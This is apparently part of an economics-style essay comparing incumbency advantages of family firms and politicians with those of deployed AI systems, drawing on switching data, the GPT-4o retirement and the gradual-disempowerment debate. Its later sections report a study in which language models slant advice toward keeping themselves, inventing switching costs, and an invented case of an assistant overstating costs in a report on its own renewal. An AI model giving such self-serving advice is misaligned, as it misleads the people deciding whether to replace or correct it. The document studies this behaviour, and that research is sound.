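Competition may take a long time to close a badly run firm. If an average Danish firm's return fell from 6.5% to 2.5%, its owners would earn much less, but the firm could continue as long as it paid its debts. A family that cares about keeping control may accept the lower return for years. If the return fell by nine points instead, the firm would lose money and would eventually have to shrink, find new funds or close.

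In the less profitable half of the Danish firms, a family successor raised the chance of bankruptcy or liquidation within three years by an estimated 17 percentage points (standard error 10), which is only weak evidence that competition removes the worst cases. Among all firms, the estimate was 6 points and could easily be due to chance. Profits fell about as much in industries with many imports as in the whole sample, so foreign competition doesn't seem to stop families from making costly appointments. In Norway, firms lost employees and assets relative to similar firms after an heir from inside the firm took over.

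A takeover could replace a poor CEO sooner, but a family that owns a majority of the shares can refuse to sell. Pérez-González found 12 cases in which a CEO who belonged to the founding family or owned a large stake died suddenly. The share price rose in 10 of them, and the average gain was 6.6%. Investors may have expected a better manager or a takeover that the CEO had been blocking, but 12 cases are too few to tell.

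Many families give up control without going bankrupt. In more than 30% of CEO changes at Norwegian family firms, the family's stake fell below a third, usually to almost nothing, which suggests that the family sold the firm. Kustec and colleagues left these firms out to compare successors under the same owners. Their results therefore cover only families that kept control and can't show how many of the others sold because competitors were beating them and how many sold because they had no child who wanted the job.

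## Which of these advantages a deployed AI system could share

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to answer customers, write software and prepare documents for decision-makers. A system that has done such work for a year may keep it because it is the best one available, but also partly because it is already in place. Any influence it keeps for the second reason is an incumbency advantage, because it comes from the system's position rather than its ability.

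For a deployed AI system, the closest counterpart to an election is the periodic decision whether to renew it, replace it or give it more to do. Suppose a hospital uses system A to draft letters to patients, and system B would do the job equally well. A hospital that had used neither would have a 50% chance of choosing A. If this hospital has a 70% chance of renewing A, being in place raises A's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points.

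No study appears to have measured an incumbency advantage for deployed AI systems with a design like those used for politicians. Public tenders might make such a study possible, because buyers often score each bid. Researchers could find contracts where the winning AI system scored barely higher than the runner-up, and compare how the two did at the next tender. As with House seats, the gap between them would count the advantage twice. Without such data, researchers can only check whether each mechanism that helps politicians could also help a deployed system.

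### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Familiarity helps an AI system only if the people who decide whether to keep it have grown used to it and value that apart from how well it works. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many with the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

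*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of the early posts. In about 13%, users said they depended on the model for work, and in about 27% they expressed attachment to it, for example as a companion. Wu used a language model to sort a larger set of posts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way it responded, 28% the lack of an equal replacement, and 11% personal support or shared history. A post could count toward two reasons.

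Only some of these reasons point to an incumbency advantage. Someone who likes GPT-4o's style might have picked it over GPT-5 after trying both for the first time, which would be selection. Trust and shared history take time to build, so users can't have them with a new model. The posts are a poor guide to users in general, since Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts.

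GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT two weeks later, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then users had to select it themselves, so this figure excludes people who didn't care which model they used. Still, most people seem to have accepted the new default. GPT-4o's devoted supporters had no vote and could only try to persuade the company, which made the decision both times.

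### How easily customers switch

Payment records describe ordinary customers better than protest posts do. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% of them were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Depending on the provider, 20 to 45% of subscribers still subscribed a year later. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts this with a rate of 91% for business software, but that figure measures revenue from companies, so it isn't directly comparable.

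These rates limit how large the incumbency advantage can be. If 45% of subscribers stay, subscribing this year can't raise the chance of subscribing next year by more than 45 percentage points. The true effect must be smaller, because some people would have signed up next year anyway. Still, the limit is high enough to allow an advantage nearly as large as Lee's estimate for US House candidates, which is about 45 points.

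Other findings by Egan and colleagues are better evidence that the advantage is small. Consumers switched providers more around major model releases, and they had much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI in general. The study leaves out free accounts and companies, which may behave differently.

Among companies, OpenAI's early lead didn't keep it in first place. The best data come from Ramp, which manages business expenses and can see which AI providers its customers pay. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, passed OpenAI by 34.4% to 32.3% of businesses (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October the shares were 44.8% and 40.6% (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

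OpenAI kept most of its customers even as Anthropic overtook it. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that Anthropic's share quadrupled in the year to April, while OpenAI's barely changed. Both could do well because a company can pay for two AI systems at once, whereas a House seat has only one holder. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that used either provider used both. In a survey of individuals for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 respondents used at least two AI models.

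This makes challenger deterrence less likely, because an AI company can win a small part of a customer's business without displacing a competitor. Rivals keep entering. For example, the share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3% in October 2026. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that Ramp's data include many technology firms but leave out large corporations that use other expense systems. Those corporations may well be slower to switch.

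Averages can also hide a minority of loyal users. *State of AI* (2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, and groups users by the month they first tried a model. Most groups left quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active five months later. The study suggests that these people had a problem no earlier model could solve and built their software around the first one that could. That would be an advantage of arriving first. But people who started later also had newer models to move to sooner, which could explain part of the difference.

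Well-known products may have another advantage when an AI system does the choosing. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how three language models chose between established brands and an invented one. When the products were identical, the models picked the invented brand only 4 to 6% of the time. A very small improvement in its rating, price, reviews or ingredients raised this to between 64 and 80%. With a slightly better rating, GPT picked the invented brand 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. The products weren't AI systems, but the overall pattern resembles the laboratory elections in which a familiar name mattered less once participants had better information.

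### Ties to other software and other models

A politician benefits from knowing the people who choose candidates. An AI system's nearest equivalent is its connections to an organization's databases, procedures and other software. Staff may also have written and carefully tested instructions that suit one model. Both make the system harder to replace, even if nobody feels attached to it.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that older versions of openly available models remain in use after newer ones appear. Companies may keep an older version because it has passed their own tests and is a safe choice, but the data cover a single period and can't show whether this is the reason.

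Prices are another hint. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites OpenRouter data from mid-2025, when closed models, which outsiders can't download, handled about 80% of the text. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. The paper attributes the higher price partly to reliability, integration and the difficulty of switching. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy, so that difficulty should matter less there than almost anywhere else. Many of its customers may simply have needed the better performance.

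Other AI systems could also help an incumbent system by favoring its work, for instance when one model screens reports written by another. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between descriptions written by people and by models. In the final version of the experiment, five models each judged all five models' descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95% of trials, while human judges did so in 36%.

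Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed these results to see whether models favor their own text in particular. The share of trials in which model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human text is

share = average + writer(i) + chooser(j) + h·own + error

Writer(i) measures how often all the models choose model *i*'s text, and chooser(j) measures how often model *j* chooses any model's text. Own is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so *h* measures a model's extra preference for its own text.

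| Texts | Model's own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 (−2.6 to +5.3) |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 (−4.6 to +2.7) |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 (−1.3 to +12.1) |
| All three together | | | +1.9 (−0.8 to +4.6) |

The combined difference could easily be zero. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points, so any preference for a model's own text is probably small compared with the gap of more than 40 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions. The models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now well out of date.

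A general preference for AI text could help an AI system competing with a person. If an organization already uses a model to screen proposals, that model's position may benefit any proposal written with AI, whichever company's model wrote it. The preference isn't an incumbency advantage, because it would help a model nobody had ever used as much as the one in place.

### Budgets, data and accumulated context

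An incumbent politician can raise money and spend it on the next campaign. An AI system may control a budget, but the money belongs to the organization, and the system has no campaign to spend it on. Its developer gains more, because subscriptions bring in revenue. Egan and colleagues note that consumers' use may also help companies improve their models, since companies generally don't train on business customers' data. These gains help the developer's next model more than the current one.

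Stored information about a user or organization is probably a more important resource. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), people said they stayed with a model because it already had their context. One kept using Google's model for his hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". Lisa reports that in early 2026 Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos and searches. This gives Gemini context that a rival would lack.

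Organizations also learn how to use a particular model. In the theory set out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that has adapted one supplier's model becomes more efficient at adapting that supplier's later models, so it has a reason to stay even if the supplier charges no exit fee.

These resources protect an incumbent less if customers can take them along. If a customer can export its documents, instructions and past conversations, a rival can start with much of the same context. Researchers could test this by checking whether more customers leave after a provider makes exporting easier.

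The pace of progress also affects whether firms switch systems. Suppose a new system would save a firm $10,000 a year, and moving to it would cost $15,000. The firm would gain $5,000 if it expects to use the new system for two years, but lose $5,000 if it expects to replace it after one. Rapid progress therefore gives firms more reasons to switch but less time to recover the cost, so an incumbent system may keep its users through several small improvements by rivals and then lose them to a large one.

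### An assistant that reports on its own renewal

Agenda control is the advantage a deployed AI system could most easily share, because its job is often to prepare options for other people. An assistant that writes the only report a manager reads is a little like an agenda setter who makes the only proposal, although the manager can always ask for another report.

AI drafts can change what people express. In the experiments for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a small Google model rewrote people's posts on political topics to improve them. On average, the rewriting made posts more favorable to every topic except atheism, where it made them less favorable. Yet the models' stated opinion of atheism was positive, so a system's stated opinions may not show how it will change someone's text.

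A writing assistant may influence people after they finish a draft. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which a biased assistant changed people's later opinions as well as their text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) finds that AI assistance also changes how readers see the writers. These studies do not examine decisions about which AI system to keep.

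Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing AI incumbency in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 language models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a possible replacement, which scored up to 5 points higher on average. In each of 1,000 scenarios, every model advised twice on whether to switch, once when told to act as the old system and once when told to act as the new one.

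The scores were identical both times, so a consistent adviser would give the same answer. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system while acting as the old one, and replacing it while acting as the new one. They call this the self-preservation rate, which describes the advice and doesn't imply that a model has feelings. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. The table gives some examples.

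| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

When acting as the old system, models often cited moving costs or risks that weren't in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs when acting as the new system. This happened most when the new system was less than 2 points better.

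An invented case shows why small differences matter most. A city office asks its AI assistant for the only report on whether to renew the assistant's own contract. A rival would bring extra benefits worth *g*, and moving would cost *c*, so the office should switch if *g* is greater than *c*. If the report overstates the cost by *e*, the office will switch only if

g > c + e

Suppose the true cost is 4 and the report puts it at 7. The report changes the decision only for rivals with a benefit between 4 and 7, since those below 4 would lose anyway and those above 7 would still win. A slanted report can therefore protect an incumbent against a slightly better rival but not against a much better one.

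The office could ask someone else for a second report. When Migliarini and colleagues had models compare two systems as outsiders, the models' advice usually agreed more with what they recommended in the role of the new system than in the role of the old one. But when the scores were close, the models often favored the old system even as outsiders, so some caution about switching is reasonable.

Instructions also help. Telling one model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, to put the company's interests first lowered its rate from 77% to 48%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered it to 32%. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering had a rate of 33% without any such instruction. In a test where the old system was a known security risk, six models still had rates of 31% to 78%.

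These models may simply have been playing the role in their instructions, much as a lawyer argues for a client. Whatever the reason, the city office would still get a slanted report. A rival's assistant might write an equally slanted one, but the office normally asks the assistant it already has. The experiment doesn't show how often organizations ask for such advice or whether they follow it, and newer models may behave differently.

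### New versions as heirs

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, it took over most of its predecessor's users at once. OpenAI could make this change without asking users, much as the majority owner of a family firm can appoint a son as chief executive. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where users choose for themselves. When a new version of Claude Sonnet appeared there, it drew users mainly from older versions.

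AI advice may also favor successors from the same company. In another test, Migliarini and colleagues used models' real names and published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although both had better results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with worse results, so its very low self-preservation rate may reflect accepting replacement too readily rather than good judgment.

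Selection probably explains much of the success of new versions. Developers usually release them because they do better in tests, whereas heirs who take over family firms often do worse than outsiders. Many of GPT-4o's supporters disagreed that its successor was better, but few other users seem to have felt strongly enough to switch back. To measure an inherited advantage, researchers would need to compare a new version with an equally good rival competing for the same users.

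A succession can also make an incumbent provider more vulnerable. GPT-4o's users had to get used to a different model whether or not they stayed with OpenAI, so leaving became relatively easier. This would fit the increase in switching that Egan and colleagues found around major releases. But a release also gives people a better model to switch to, which could also explain the increase.

Like a politician's advantage, which can be personal or partisan, an AI system's advantage could belong to the model or to its developer. When a model is retired, users would leave the developer if the advantage was the model's, but move to the developer's next model if it was the developer's, as voters may support a party's new candidate. The small share of people who still chose GPT-4o suggests that whatever advantage OpenAI had in ChatGPT belonged mostly to the company. Businesses that have built software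 around one version may be more attached to the model itself. Retirement removes a model much as a term limit removes a politician, so researchers with payment data could compare customers who relied on a retiring model with similar customers of the same company who didn't.

### No fixed term, no property and many copies

An elected politician usually keeps the office until the term ends, but an AI system has no guaranteed term. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of GPT-4o's successors, from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Customers can also stop using a system whenever their contracts with the supplier allow. Whether an AI system keeps its position therefore depends entirely on other people's decisions, though its advice may influence those decisions.

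An AI system also can't own anything, so it has no shares or savings to leave to a new version. The new version receives only what the developer and the customer choose to give it, such as the old version's users or access to the same files.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. The title gave Diella a public role but not a minister's legal responsibility, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it.

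The most important difference between a politician and an AI model may be that the model can be copied. A politician can usually hold only one seat, while copies of one model can work in thousands of organizations. If a model gives slanted advice about its own replacement, it may do so in all of them at once. Copying also helps challengers, because a developer can supply a rival model to many customers in a day, while a party may need years to develop an experienced candidate.

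A deployed AI system could also make the incumbency advantage much easier to measure. Researchers can't run the same politician as both incumbent and challenger in one race, but Migliarini and colleagues could put the same model in both roles. A large organization could do a more realistic experiment by randomly giving some departments system A and others system B, then asking them a year later which one they want. If 80% of the departments with A chose A, and 50% of the departments with B did, the 30-point difference would come from which system they already had. This would work even if A were the better system, because the departments wouldn't have chosen which system they started with.

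### Gradual disempowerment or normal technology

Researchers disagree about what would happen if organizations gave AI systems more and more of their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover by AI. These institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces people one task at a time, that need shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives could cause this loss of influence even if no AI system is openly hostile, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

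*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. It accepts that AI may transform society but objects to treating it like a separate species. In a presentation of the same title, Narayanan emphasizes the large gap between AI models and useful products. If adoption is slow, institutions have time to adapt, and the difficulty of replacing a system looks more like an ordinary problem with a supplier.

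Both positions have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' assume uninterrupted technological progress. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds newer evidence to objections that the writer Scott Alexander had already made. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but that has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

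Recent spending gives each side some support. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI, but the median firm spent only $16.32 per employee a month. Most firms can't have handed over much of their work for that little, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now. But the median among the 1% of firms that spent the most was $10,200, which shows that some firms are moving much faster.

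The evidence that customers readily switch between AI systems is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment than it may seem, because it concerns competition between AI providers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI replacing people. A city office could change AI suppliers every year and never consider giving the work back to its staff, especially if those who knew how to do it had left. To measure AI's incumbency advantage over people, researchers would have to compare offices that narrowly decided to automate a task with offices that narrowly decided not to, and see how many of each had people doing it several years later.
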